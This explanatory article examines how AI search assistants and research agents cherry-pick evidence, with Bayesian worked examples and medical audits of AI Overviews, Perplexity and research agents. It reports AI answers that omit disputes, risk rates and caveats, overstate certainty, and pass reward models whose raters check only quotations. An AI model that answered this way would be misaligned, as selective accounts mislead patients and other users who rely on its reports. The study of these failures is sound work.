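# Cherry-picked evidence and omitted counter-evidence in AI-generated answers

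## What is a cherry-picked AI answer?

A cherry-picked AI answer supports a claim with genuine evidence but leaves out relevant evidence against it. The problem concerns AI assistants that search for documents and cite them, and it can arise even when every sentence in the answer is true. In an invented example, someone who sleeps badly asks an assistant whether a herbal supplement works. Researchers have run five trials of it. In the smallest, with 60 participants, people who took the supplement fell asleep 14 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. The other four found no difference. The assistant reports only the 14-minute result, says it came from a randomised trial, and quotes the paper accurately with a link. The reader orders a bottle, but probably would not have done so after seeing all five results.

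This counts as cherry-picking because it leaves the reader more confident in the claim than the whole evidence warrants, whether or not anyone intended that. In everyday speech, people often use the word to accuse someone of deliberate deception, such as a lobbyist who knows about the other trials and hides them. But people also cherry-pick without noticing, and it is hard to say what intent would mean for a language model. The answer misleads the reader just as much with or without intent. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, uses a similar test, comparing the interpretation that a preview invites with the one that the full context supports.

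Every answer omits nearly everything written on its subject, so omission alone cannot be the fault. The missing material has to be counter-evidence, meaning findings that contradict the claim or should lower a reader's confidence in it. If the four unfavourable trials had been so badly run that we could learn nothing from them, leaving them out would have done little harm. Defining cherry-picking by its effect therefore requires someone to judge what the whole evidence shows before calling an answer cherry-picked, and on contested questions others will dispute that judgement.

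### From question to cited answer

The simplest systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system always finds documents first and a language model then writes an answer from them.

1. The system turns the user's question into a search query, either by passing the words on unchanged or by having a model rewrite them.
2. A search engine scores the documents in its index against the query and returns a ranked list, best match first.
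3. The system cuts the list off at some depth and selects passages from the documents that remain, because the model can take in only so much text.
4. The model writes an answer with the question and the passages in front of it.
5. The model attaches citations, which link sentences of the answer to passages.

Almost every step in producing an AI answer leaves some material out. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined a typical medical configuration, which gave the model the 16 highest-ranked passages. A trial report ranked seventeenth could then enter the answer only through what the model had retained from its training.

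Some designs show the model even less of the evidence. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system built at DeepMind. GopherCite sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged. It then had the model write several candidate answers, showing it a single web page for each, and returned the highest-scoring one. Each answer relied on one quotation, and the procedure did not require the model to compare pages.

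A deep research agent repeats these steps many times. It runs searches in sequence, decides what to read and when to stop, then writes a cited report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce such an agent to three actions: searching, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetching, which returns the text of one page; and stopping. The agent chooses again after each result, so what it has already found can influence what it looks for next. Commercial products differ in speed and citation style, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI research tools, these systems increasingly share one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising.

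Because a search returns only snippets, an agent can retrieve a page without reading it. In August 2026, for example, Walters, Chen and Toni asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered yes, citing an outdated article on PayPal's own site. The answer was wrong because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

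An agent may open a page and still leave its contents out of the answer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early OpenAI browsing system of the same name, in which the model could search, follow links, scroll, and copy extracts into a list of references. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and those extracts, and no longer had access to anything it had seen but not copied.

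Some newer systems divide the work among several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) concerns a system in which a planner writes a plan, several "researcher" models each write a one-page note, and a writer composes the report from the plan, the notes and a list of verified addresses. If a researcher model reads about an unfavourable trial and leaves it out of its note, the writer has no obvious way to learn about the trial and include it in the report.

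### Where counter-evidence drops out

A finding can go missing in three different places, and the place determines how much an evaluator (any person or model that judges the answer) must read to notice the omission.

Sometimes the counter-evidence is elsewhere in the cited source. For example, the paper on the favourable sleep trial might add, two pages after the quoted sentence, that the benefit had vanished by week eight. Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a real case in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*. A search for "should i get double mastectomy" produced a cited line saying that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to avoid a return of the cancer. The source made clear that a double mastectomy has no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with specific genetic mutations.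 A patient reading the answer could easily mistake this hope for a medical finding. To catch the omission, an evaluator has to read the whole cited document, not just the quoted lines that an ordinary citation check covers. This is tedious but feasible, since the answer links to the source.

In other cases the search returned the counter-evidence but the answer left it out. For example, two of the four unfavourable sleep trials might have ranked fourth and seventh in the results. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked the search assistant Perplexity "Should we all get vaccinated?" in September 2025. It retrieved reliable documents with differing views, some of which named exceptions such as severe allergies, but answered that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. Several standard scoring methods would accept this answer, because they pool the retrieved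 documents and accept a claim if any one of them supports it.

To notice this kind of omission, an evaluator needs a list of everything the system retrieved, which the finished answer may not show, and has to read the documents the system didn't use. If the system retrieved only a snippet, the evaluator has to open the full page. This can take a lot of work. For their medical study, Kim's team broke expert answers to 200 questions into 1,924 statements that an adequate reply must contain. Medical experts then compared every statement with each of the 16 passages retrieved for its question, which took 30,784 judgements before anyone had looked at a generated answer. But the method can reveal a missing counter-finding only if the expert's own answer included it.

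Omissions are hardest to see when the system never retrieved the missing evidence. If the last two sleep trials appeared in journals that no query turned up, neither the answer nor the list of retrieved documents would mention them, and an evaluator could read every page the system read and still find the answer fair. Only an independent search would reveal the missing trials. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) distinguish a claim "supported by a text" from one "supported by scientific consensus", and argue that a checker of research reports has to go beyond the report's own citations. They add that verifying a single claim can take hours and that a report may contain hundreds of claims.

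Researchers make the task manageable by comparing the evidence an answer used with a candidate pool, a set of documents chosen in advance. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took its pool for medical questions from a benchmark built on systematic reviews, which search for all research on a question by a stated procedure and weigh it together. The 200 test questions had 3,169 candidate studies, about 16 each. An evaluator can use such a pool to identify exactly which findings in it an answer omitted. But the pool is only a stand-in, and Xiao and colleagues point out that agreement with it establishes nothing certain about the open web or the true answer to the question.

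The location also matters when repairing the system. A model that read its sources more carefully would have found the sentence about week eight but still missed the two trials that no query retrieved.

### Other ways a citation can fail

Most public discussion of unreliable AI citations concerns faults other than cherry-picking, which call for different checks. The best known is the invented reference. A language model writes by predicting the next piece of text, and academic references follow such a rigid template that a model can easily produce a convincing author, title and year for a paper that never existed, as *GhostCite* (2026) explains. Retrieval reduces the opportunity for this, because the system has real documents to cite, but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues had to separate "self-generated" references, which matched no retrieved passage, from those the models drew from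 retrieved passages. A database search will usually show whether a reference exists.

A real reference may also fail to support the sentence it accompanies. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such misrepresentations into nine categories, including a changed number (30% of participants becomes 50%), a reversed finding, and a result about Twitter that the citing author extends to all social media. The test compares one citing sentence with one passage from the cited work, and a citation is incorrect when the passage does not support the sentence. The citation in the sleep answer is correct by that test because the comparison does not include the other four trials.

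Cherry-picking and faulty citation support can overlap. If the assistant had written "the supplement works" and cited the one small trial, a strict checker could have called that an over-generalisation, and so a fault in citation support. But the assistant could avoid this objection by describing only what happened "in a randomised trial", and the reader would come away with much the same impression. Tightening the wording of individual sentences therefore does not prevent cherry-picking, though it may sometimes expose it.

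Altered quotations are the easiest fault to rule out, because a program can compare a quotation with its source character by character. After its first round of training, the largest GopherCite model produced perfect verbatim quotations about 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues then restricted the model, when quoting, to text that occurred in the retrieved documents. This guarantees that quotations are verbatim, but the model still chooses which passages to quote.

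### Ratings, reward models and the use of quotations

Developers had a practical reason for wanting quotations, which comes from how they train these systems. No one can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question, so developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Because collecting these ratings is slow and expensive, they then train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would choose. Nakano and colleagues gathered about 21,500 such comparisons for WebGPT and trained their final reward models on around 16,000 of them.

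A reward model of this type gives each answer a single number. If answers A and B receive scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means a chance of about 73%. Developers can have the system write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, as the largest WebGPT model did with 64 answers. Or they can use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it tends to write answers that score well. Either way, the system's answers move towards whatever the raters rewarded and reflect any habits the raters have of overlooking things.

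A rater who sees a factual claim without sources, about sleep medicine for example, would have to research it before judging it, and few raters have the time or the training. Quotations reduce this work. Nakano and colleagues argued that it is much easier to judge how well a set of sources supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that raters agree more often when judging support. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quoted evidence was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

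Checking a quotation is quicker than reading the whole source. GopherCite's reward model saw only the question, the answer and the quotation the system had selected, because the developers wanted it to judge from the same material as the human users. A rater who sees only this material can tell whether the quotation fits the claim but can't know what the rest of the document says. The original WebGPT and GopherCite papers both warned that cherry-picked evidence could get through.

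## How can accurate citations lead to a false conclusion?

Accurate citations can lead to a false conclusion because evidence that strongly supports a claim on its own may support it weakly, or not at all, when combined with the rest of the evidence. Philosophers guard against this with the requirement of total evidence. Anyone deciding how confident to be in a claim must consider all the relevant evidence they have, and may leave an item out only if including it would not change the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) makes the same point about belief, explaining that good support from part of one's evidence is not enough because the rest may defeat that support.

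The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the requirement in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). According to the encyclopedia's *Inductive Logic*, he considered it part of the methodology of induction, which concerns how people should apply probabilities. So someone who calculates a probability from three trials and ignores nine others may get a figure that is correct relative to those three trials but is a poor basis for a bet.

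The encyclopedia's *Notes to Evidence* cite a 1960 paper by Carl Hempel as a classic discussion of the requirement. Without it, true premises can make opposite outcomes look nearly certain. Penicillin cures most streptococcal infections, so a patient who takes it will very probably recover, but a patient with a resistant strain very probably won't. Both statements are true and may apply to the same patient, so a doctor who knows about the resistant strain should not quote only the first.

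The requirement covers only the evidence a person has. A reader who is given three trials cannot weigh nine others they have never heard of, so they might seem to meet the requirement by weighing those three. But the fact that somebody or something chose those three trials is also part of their evidence.

*Evidence* distinguishes two ways in which new information can defeat old. Suppose a stranger tells you his name is Fritz. If a credible witness says his name is Leopold, this rebuts the stranger's claim. If you learn instead that the stranger is a pathological liar, you have no evidence for any other name, but you have much less reason to believe the one he gave. An unfavourable drug trial is like the witness's statement. Learning that an assistant picked its trials for their results is more like learning that the stranger is a liar, because it gives no evidence against the drug but weakens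 the link between the trials and the conclusion.

### Twelve trials, three conclusions

In an invented example, researchers have run twelve trials of a drug, and three came out favourable and nine unfavourable. A trial comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not. The trials are independent. Before seeing any results, a reader gives the drug a 50% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 1.

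Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each favourable trial multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each unfavourable trial multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. A reader who sees the three favourable trials and takes them for the whole record calculates:

odds = 4³ = 64, so probability = 64/65 ≈ 98.5%.

A reader of all twelve calculates:

odds = 4³ × (1/4)⁹ = 1/4,096, so probability = 1/4,097 ≈ 0.02%.

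If the assistant had shown three unfavourable trials instead, a trusting reader would have arrived at a probability of 1/65, or about 1.5%. Two assistants could therefore cite the same record accurately and leave their readers almost certain of opposite conclusions.

A reader who knows that twelve trials exist, and that the assistant shows three favourable ones whenever there are at least three, learns only that at least three of the twelve were favourable. To measure how strong this evidence is, we need its probability in each case, which is one minus the probability of zero, one or two favourable results. There are 12 ways to have exactly one favourable trial and 66 ways to have exactly two.

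If the drug works: 1 − (0.2¹² + 12 × 0.8 × 0.2¹¹ + 66 × 0.8² × 0.2¹⁰) ≈ 0.999995.

If it does not, the probability is 1 − (0.8¹² + 12 × 0.2 × 0.8¹¹ + 66 × 0.2² × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 1 − (0.069 + 0.206 + 0.283) ≈ 0.442.

The odds that the drug works are 0.999995/0.442 ≈ 2.26, so the probability is 2.26/3.26 ≈ 69%. If the drug were useless, the same three citations would still appear 44% of the time, so they are much weaker evidence than the trusting reader assumed.

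Even so, 69% is far above 0.02%. The reader who knows the rule has reasoned correctly and, across many such drugs, would be right to expect 69% to work. In this case the reader still leans toward the wrong conclusion, because reasoning can't recover the nine results that the answer left out.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the same problem with a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave facts out. He tells a buyer that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds are more likely to have. If the buyer took every such statement at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make the buyer believe anything. The buyer's actual evidence is that the arguer chose to mention the stamp. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* adds that such evidence can still be useful if considered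 with care, which in the drug example still gives a rise from 50% to 69%.

The Monty Hall puzzle shows how the rule for selecting evidence affects what the evidence supports. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Door 2 now has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize, although many people think doors 1 and 2 are equally likely. If the prize is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3, whereas if it is behind door 1, he could have opened either door 2 or door 3, and we assume he would choose at random. If he had instead opened one of those two doors blindly and happened to reveal a goat, the contestant would have seen the same thing, but doors 1 and 2 would be equally likely.

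In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) trace the error to leaving the host's procedure, or "protocol", out of the calculation. Including it gives the right answer, but they note that the relevant probabilities aren't always clear even then. Readers of AI answers usually face the same uncertainty.

### When silence is bad news

Suspicion can work much better than it did for the reader at 69%. Economists have found conditions under which it forces full disclosure. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product of unknown quality and whose commission rises with the amount he sells. He can withhold any of the data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. An assistant that can quote only verbatim text is under a similar restriction.

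If the buyer can detect withholding and communication costs nothing, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. The proof is short. Write x for the full data, r(x) for what the salesman reports and E for the buyer's expected quality. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would:

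E[quality | x] ≤ E[quality | r(x)], for every possible x.

But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides of this inequality must have the same average. They must therefore be equal in every case, so the report hides nothing relevant.

The buyer assumes that anything missing is as bad as it could be, so a seller with mediocre data does better to show it. A buyer who knows that the seller could have shown all twelve trials would treat the nine missing ones as unfavourable. That gives 0.02%, the same figure as the full record.

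Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones that fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The reader at 69% is in a similar position. A seller with twelve good results and room for only three would also have to omit nine, so the omission reveals little. The same omission should therefore worry a reader more in a forty-page report than in a three-sentence reply.

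To infer unfavorable evidence from a speaker's silence, a reader must know that more evidence exists, that the speaker had it and had room for it, and which way the speaker leans. Users of AI answers rarely know any of this.

The number of documents makes a large difference. The table repeats the 69% calculation for other numbers of documents, again assuming that the assistant shows three favourable trials whenever at least three exist.

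| Trials that exist | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 30 | 51% |

When an AI answer accurately cites three trials that favor a drug, the reader is right to trust it if those are the only trials. If there are thirty, the three citations are almost worthless, because thirty trials of a useless drug would nearly always include three that favor it. The reader can't tell these cases apart because the answer looks the same in both. Milgrom's main result assumes, in effect, that a buyer can verify the seller's claim "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggests studying a version in which the buyer cannot check how much data there is, but does not explore it. An AI assistant can write that it has covered all the evidence, but that statement gives the reader no way to check.

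The reader also doesn't know whether the assistant had seen the missing trials. When a salesman doesn't mention a test he has seen, his silence suggests that the result was unfavourable. But if the assistant's searches never retrieved the nine unfavourable trials, their absence from the answer is no evidence of what their results were.

The direction of any bias is harder still to guess. A buyer knows that a salesman wants to sell, but an assistant usually earns no commission on its conclusion. Its bias might come from the wording of the question, the search engine or the training, and might favour the opposite side on the next question. Suppose a reader knows that twelve trials exist and thinks it equally likely that the assistant picked favourable ones or drew three at random. A random draw gives three favourable trials with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the drug works and 0.2³ = 0.008 if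 it does not. Averaging these with the earlier figures for picked trials gives 0.756 and 0.225, which puts the probability that the drug works at about 77%. The estimate has risen again only because the reader is unsure how the assistant chose the trials.

A reader's suspicion also doesn't make the assistant disclose more. Milgrom's salesman discloses because he expects the buyer to punish silence, but a search engine will not rank an unfavourable trial higher because one user has doubts. Milgrom mentions courtrooms as another use for such models, and there the opposing lawyer would produce the nine trials. A person reading a single AI answer would have to search for them alone.

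An answer can include a point against its own conclusion and still mislead, though some readers may find the point reassuring. *Strategic Argumentation*, a game-theoretic paper on how experts present arguments, notes that biased experts often include such points. It cites an advertisement for dBase IV which admitted that the software cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. If the assistant in the drug example cited three favourable trials and one of the nine unfavourable ones, a reader who thought these four were the whole record would reach odds of 4³ × 1/4 = 16, or about 94%. Including the unfavourable trial makes the answer look fairer but lowers the reader's confidence by less than five percentage points.

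### Short answers have to leave things out

Every useful answer has to select evidence, but it can be brief without leaving out one side. Someone who asks about a sleeping pill does not want twelve trial reports. "Three of twelve trials favoured the drug" is shorter than most descriptions of a single trial, and in the example it contains all the information in the full record. Real trials differ in size and quality, so a bare count can also mislead. A good systematic review accounts for these differences, and if one exists, an assistant can report its result in a sentence.

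When an assistant has to pick individual studies, the danger is in choosing them by their results. Suppose it draws three of the twelve trials at random. Of the 220 possible sets, 84 contain no favourable trial, 108 contain one, 27 contain two and one contains all three. The answer would point the right way in the 192 sets with at most one favourable trial, or 87% of the time. Random selection would sometimes mislead, but not in a consistent direction, and drawing more trials would reduce the error. Choosing the largest or best-run trials should usually do better than chance, provided nobody looks at the results first.

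Grünwald and Halpern discuss a formal version of this condition, which statisticians call "coarsening at random". Roughly, a reader can take a true report at face value if the chance of receiving it is the same in every situation where it is true. They show that this happens rather infrequently. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a die. An informant says either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, and tosses a coin to choose when both are true. On hearing "between 1 and 4", a listener might think there is a 50% chance that the result is 3 or 4. If the die is fair, the chance is one in three, because a 1 or 2 always produces that report and a 3 or 4 produces it only half the time. The condition fails in this example however the informant chooses between the two reports.

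A selection rule can favour certain results even if results aren't one of its criteria. For example, a search engine that matches wording might retrieve 90% of favourable trials but only 30% of unfavourable ones because of how authors happen to write. From three favourable and nine unfavourable trials, it would return an average of 2.7 of each. A reader who took this even split at face value would stay about 50% confident, when the whole record gives 0.02%, and would have no obvious reason to suspect a problem. A larger literature wouldn't help, because the same engine would return about 270 of each from 300 favourable and 900 unfavourable trials.

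## What do AI answers to medical questions leave out?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, AI answers to medical questions often left out facts a patient would need to judge a risk, such as how rare a complication is or how weak the evidence for a treatment is. Some answers also contained plain errors, but some systems covered the evidence well. Medicine is a good field for studying omissions because researchers can compare answers with systematic reviews and physicians' checklists.

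### How the wording of a question changes the answer

Wong and colleagues, who reported the misleading mastectomy answer, also ran a larger test, sending 178 queries to Perplexity and to Google AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. For each of 13 disputed diagnoses, such as chronic Lyme disease and wind turbine syndrome, they searched once for the name and twice for the symptoms, wording the two symptom searches slightly differently. For each of 28 procedures, from breast biopsies to heart transplants, they asked why it was safe, why it was dangerous and, in up to three wordings, what complications it had. They collected Perplexity's answers on one day and Google's on three days. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether each answer mentioned certain facts.

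| What the answer mentioned | Google AI Overviews | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The dispute, after a search for the diagnosis by name | 100% | 100% |
| The dispute, after a search for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| How often complications occur, after a search for complications | 4% | 5% |
| Benefits of the procedure, after a search for complications | 6% | 10% |

The missing disputes are the clearest cases of cherry-picking here. Both products mentioned the dispute every time someone searched for the diagnosis by name, so they could evidently find it. Wong and colleagues add that answers about symptoms left out the dispute even though the original sources discussed it. Someone who searches for the symptoms of chronic Lyme disease probably believes that the condition exists, and a list of symptoms gives them no reason to doubt it. The answer may copy the symptoms accurately from its sources,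 but it fails by omitting the dispute.

The answers about complications also left out how often they occur. A list of infection, bleeding and blood clots reads the same whether these affect one patient in ten or one in ten thousand. Wong and colleagues consider the objection that a patient who asks about complications may already know the benefits, and that unrequested information is patronising clutter. They reply that people searching for health information tend to favour whatever confirms their beliefs, and that recommendations against their preferences reduce this tendency. The objection seems reasonable for benefits but weaker for rates, because a patient can't judge the risk of an operation without knowing how often things go wrong.

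The team measured how much the sources cited for the "safe" and "dangerous" questions overlapped, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of pages two answers share divided by the number of different pages they cite between them. If one answer cites pages A, B, C and D and the other cites C, D, E and F, they share two of six pages and score about 0.33. Identical lists score 1 and lists with no shared pages score 0. The average was 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity.

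These figures make the overlap look smaller than it is. Two equally long lists with a similarity of 0.31 share nearly half their pages, and at 0.16 they share a little over a quarter. Some difference is also unsurprising because search engines match pages to the words of a query. Two answers to the same question may differ too, and without that overlap as a baseline, it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the slant of the wording.

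Opposite questions could produce answers that used opposite facts from the same page. On the same day, the same search engine gave one answer on why a double mastectomy is dangerous and another on why it is safe, both citing the same Medical News Today article. Wong and colleagues describe the article as a balanced list of pros and cons. The "dangerous" answer called the operation major surgery with a higher risk of infection, bleeding, blood clots and nerve damage than removing one breast. The "safe" answer said the operation was safe for people at very high risk of breast cancer, particularly those with BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutations, because it greatly reduces their chance of getting the disease.

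A patient deciding whether to have the operation needs both sets of facts. The "safe" answer also gives a benefit of the surgery, preventing cancer, instead of evidence that the surgery is safe. Questions about kidney transplants produced a similar pair of answers from one NHS page. The "dangerous" answer mentioned blood clots and nerve damage, while the "safe" answer mentioned the very low risk of getting cancer from a donated kidney.

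The percentages describe products that have since changed; Perplexity, for example, was then running a model based on Llama 3.1. The team generated the queries from templates written with advice from physicians, not from records of real searches, and someone who asks "why is hysterectomy dangerous?" is practically asking for one side. People checked only some of GPT-4o's labels, mainly the uncertain ones. The samples were also small. Perplexity's 69% comes from 26 queries, so changing two labels would have moved it by about eight percentage points.

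A later study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025), found no statistically significant association between the slant of a question and the slant of the answer (p = 0.08). In April 2025, Hu, Baumann and colleagues rewrote yes-or-no questions about pregnancy and baby care in three ways, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" All three versions produced an AI Overview for 118 questions. Human coders rated whether each of the 354 answers focused mainly on benefits, mainly on harms, or on both equally.

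The two results are compatible, partly because "why is it dangerous?" assumes a danger that "is it unsafe?" leaves open. Hu and colleagues suggest that Google may have corrected for slanted wording, or that most sources agree on pregnancy and baby care. They also measured the overall slant of each answer, while Wong's team counted shared sources, and two answers can have the same slant but cite different sources. A p-value of 0.08 doesn't rule out a modest effect. Comparing the three answers to each question directly might have revealed a smaller shift, but the test treated all 354 answers as separate cases.

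### AI conclusions compared with systematic reviews

Several teams have compared AI conclusions with those of systematic reviews from Cochrane. Cochrane is a non-profit organisation whose reviewers grade the certainty of their findings as high, moderate, low or very low.

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 language models on MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave the models the studies behind each finding, so the models didn't have to search for them, and used abstracts where they couldn't get the full text. One question was whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medication does, fewer, or the same number. A model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with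 the review on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60%.

Retrieval cannot explain these failures, because the models were given the studies. They did worst when the review called an effect uncertain, and often gave a definite answer instead. Although this is an error rather than an omission, it affects a reader much as a missing caveat would. A patient is told that a treatment works but not that the trials behind it were weak.

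DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but on only 41% when none did. A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies reached, for example when several small trials each report a benefit but the reviewers judge them all too flawed to rely on. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards weak studies. They found that the pattern persisted when they told the models to consider study design and grade the evidence.

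The 41% figure needs some care because the team decided whether a study agreed with the review by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. DeepSeek V3 may have misread the studies for some of the questions on which "no study agreed", and misreading them would also make it do badly on those questions.

Consumer products have to find the evidence as well as weigh it. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) put questions from 268 recent Cochrane reviews to AI Overviews, Google's AI Mode and OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians. They broke each review's conclusion into single facts and had a model check how many the answer covered. In an invented example, a review of a sleep supplement might conclude that it may not help people fall asleep, that the trials were small, that none lasted beyond eight weeks and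 that two reported daytime drowsiness. An answer that gave only the first of these would cover 25%. The team also checked whether the answer contradicted the review.

| Product | Average share of the review's facts covered | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Mode | 38% | 59% |
| Google AI Overviews | 37% | 56% |
| OpenEvidence | 54% | 51% |

All three products left out facts and made errors, even though the team had not blocked their access to the reviews. The coverage figures are more reliable than the contradiction figures, because two physicians who labelled a sample of facts agreed 83% of the time on coverage but only 69% of the time on whether the review supported a fact, contradicted it or did neither. A single contradiction was enough to count against an answer, so longer answers had more chances to fail. A missing fact isn't always counter-evidence,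 since it might favour the treatment.

Jung and colleagues read 20 logs from agents in a related test. In 18 of the logs, the agents made mistakes when combining evidence. Some stated "very uncertain" findings too confidently, and others gave effect sizes that appeared in no source. Agents made mistakes in finding or choosing sources in only six logs. This small sample suggests that better searching alone would leave many failures in place.

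Finding the review still helped a lot. When the team blocked access to Cochrane reviews, OpenAI's o3-deep-research fell from 0.51 to 0.34 out of 1 on a combined score for correctness and coverage. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.41 under the same restriction.

The agents in a November 2026 test did much better. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published since July. The models worked as agents and searched two databases of medical research. When they could find the reviews, they gave the correct direction of effect in 93% to 97% of runs and stated the certainty to within one grade in 96% to 98%. Their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1.

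The agents lost more points on caveats. In 11% to 21% of runs, the agent did not report a harm in line with the review (or a second outcome, if the review reported no harm), although the instructions had asked for harms. The scoring does not distinguish omitted harms from misreported ones. In 19% to 33% of runs, the wording did not match the certainty of the evidence, usually because it was too strong. For example, an agent could label the evidence "low certainty" in one part of its answer but overstate it in another, writing that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence justified only "may make".

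Reading the review made the largest difference. When the agent had read it, 2.3% of answers failed, compared with 29.8% when the agent never retrieved it. The agents were not randomly assigned to read the review, so harder questions might explain part of this gap, but a large difference remained between runs on the same question. The agents retrieved only about 4% to 6% of the studies that the reviews cited, so they were mostly finding and reporting the reviewers' synthesis. This is good for users because the reviewers have already weighed both sides, but it helps less with the many questions that have no recent review.

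Gumus also ran 40 of the questions with the reviews hidden, and average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Part of the drop came from agents that searched until they hit the message limit, which left 43 of 160 runs without an answer. The answers that failed were usually too cautious. Of 17 that an AI model classified, ten gave a lower certainty than the review and two overclaimed. Polzak and colleagues had found that models were not cautious enough, but their basic instructions did not ask models to grade the evidence, and Gumus's did. Gumus wrote the scoring rules alone, and no physician had yet checked them or the grades.

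Instructions may also partly explain why these agents scored so much higher than the products in Jung's audit. Gumus told the agents to report the effect, its certainty and the harms, then graded them on roughly those points. Jung and colleagues checked the products' ordinary answers against every fact in the review's conclusion. The systems differed too, so the two studies can't show how much the instructions contributed.

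Longer research seems to improve coverage somewhat. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test based on medical guidelines, deep research agents covered an average of 44% of the expected claims, compared with 33% for language models with a search tool. The agents also wrote much longer reports, which gave them more room to cover the claims, but they still missed more than half on average.

### Health summaries in search results

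Far more people see Google's AI Overviews than use a research agent. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a checklist for each question. A checklist gives points for what a good answer should include, such as saying that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. It deducts points for bad advice, such as taking a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after missing one. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the checklists.

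The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Omission was the main failure. Even in the accuracy score, missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and incorrect statements for the other 11%. But the overviews also made dangerous errors. For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews made at least one such claim on 22% of these questions. They did much better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 95% of 413 cases.

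The completeness score probably makes the overviews look worse than they are. OpenAI designed HealthBench for chatbots, which can write at length, while the overviews averaged 283 words. The checklists also include useful next steps and warning signs, not only caveats, so a score of 22% does not mean that 78% of the counter-evidence was missing.

Citations barely helped to show which overviews were accurate. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 57% of the cited statements were supported by a cited page. But overviews with better citation support were no more accurate (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship), and overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest. One possible explanation is that the model writes mainly from what it learned in training and finds matching sources afterwards, although the team could not test this.

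In January 2026, The Guardian reported that some of Google's AI health overviews left out important context and others were wrong. A search for the normal range of liver blood tests returned many numbers but did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. This could lead someone to misread their own result. Another overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists called the opposite of standard advice, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Google then removed the overviews for certain liver-test searches, but only for specific phrases that had been flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Journalists look for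 striking cases, so the investigation doesn't show how common such answers are.

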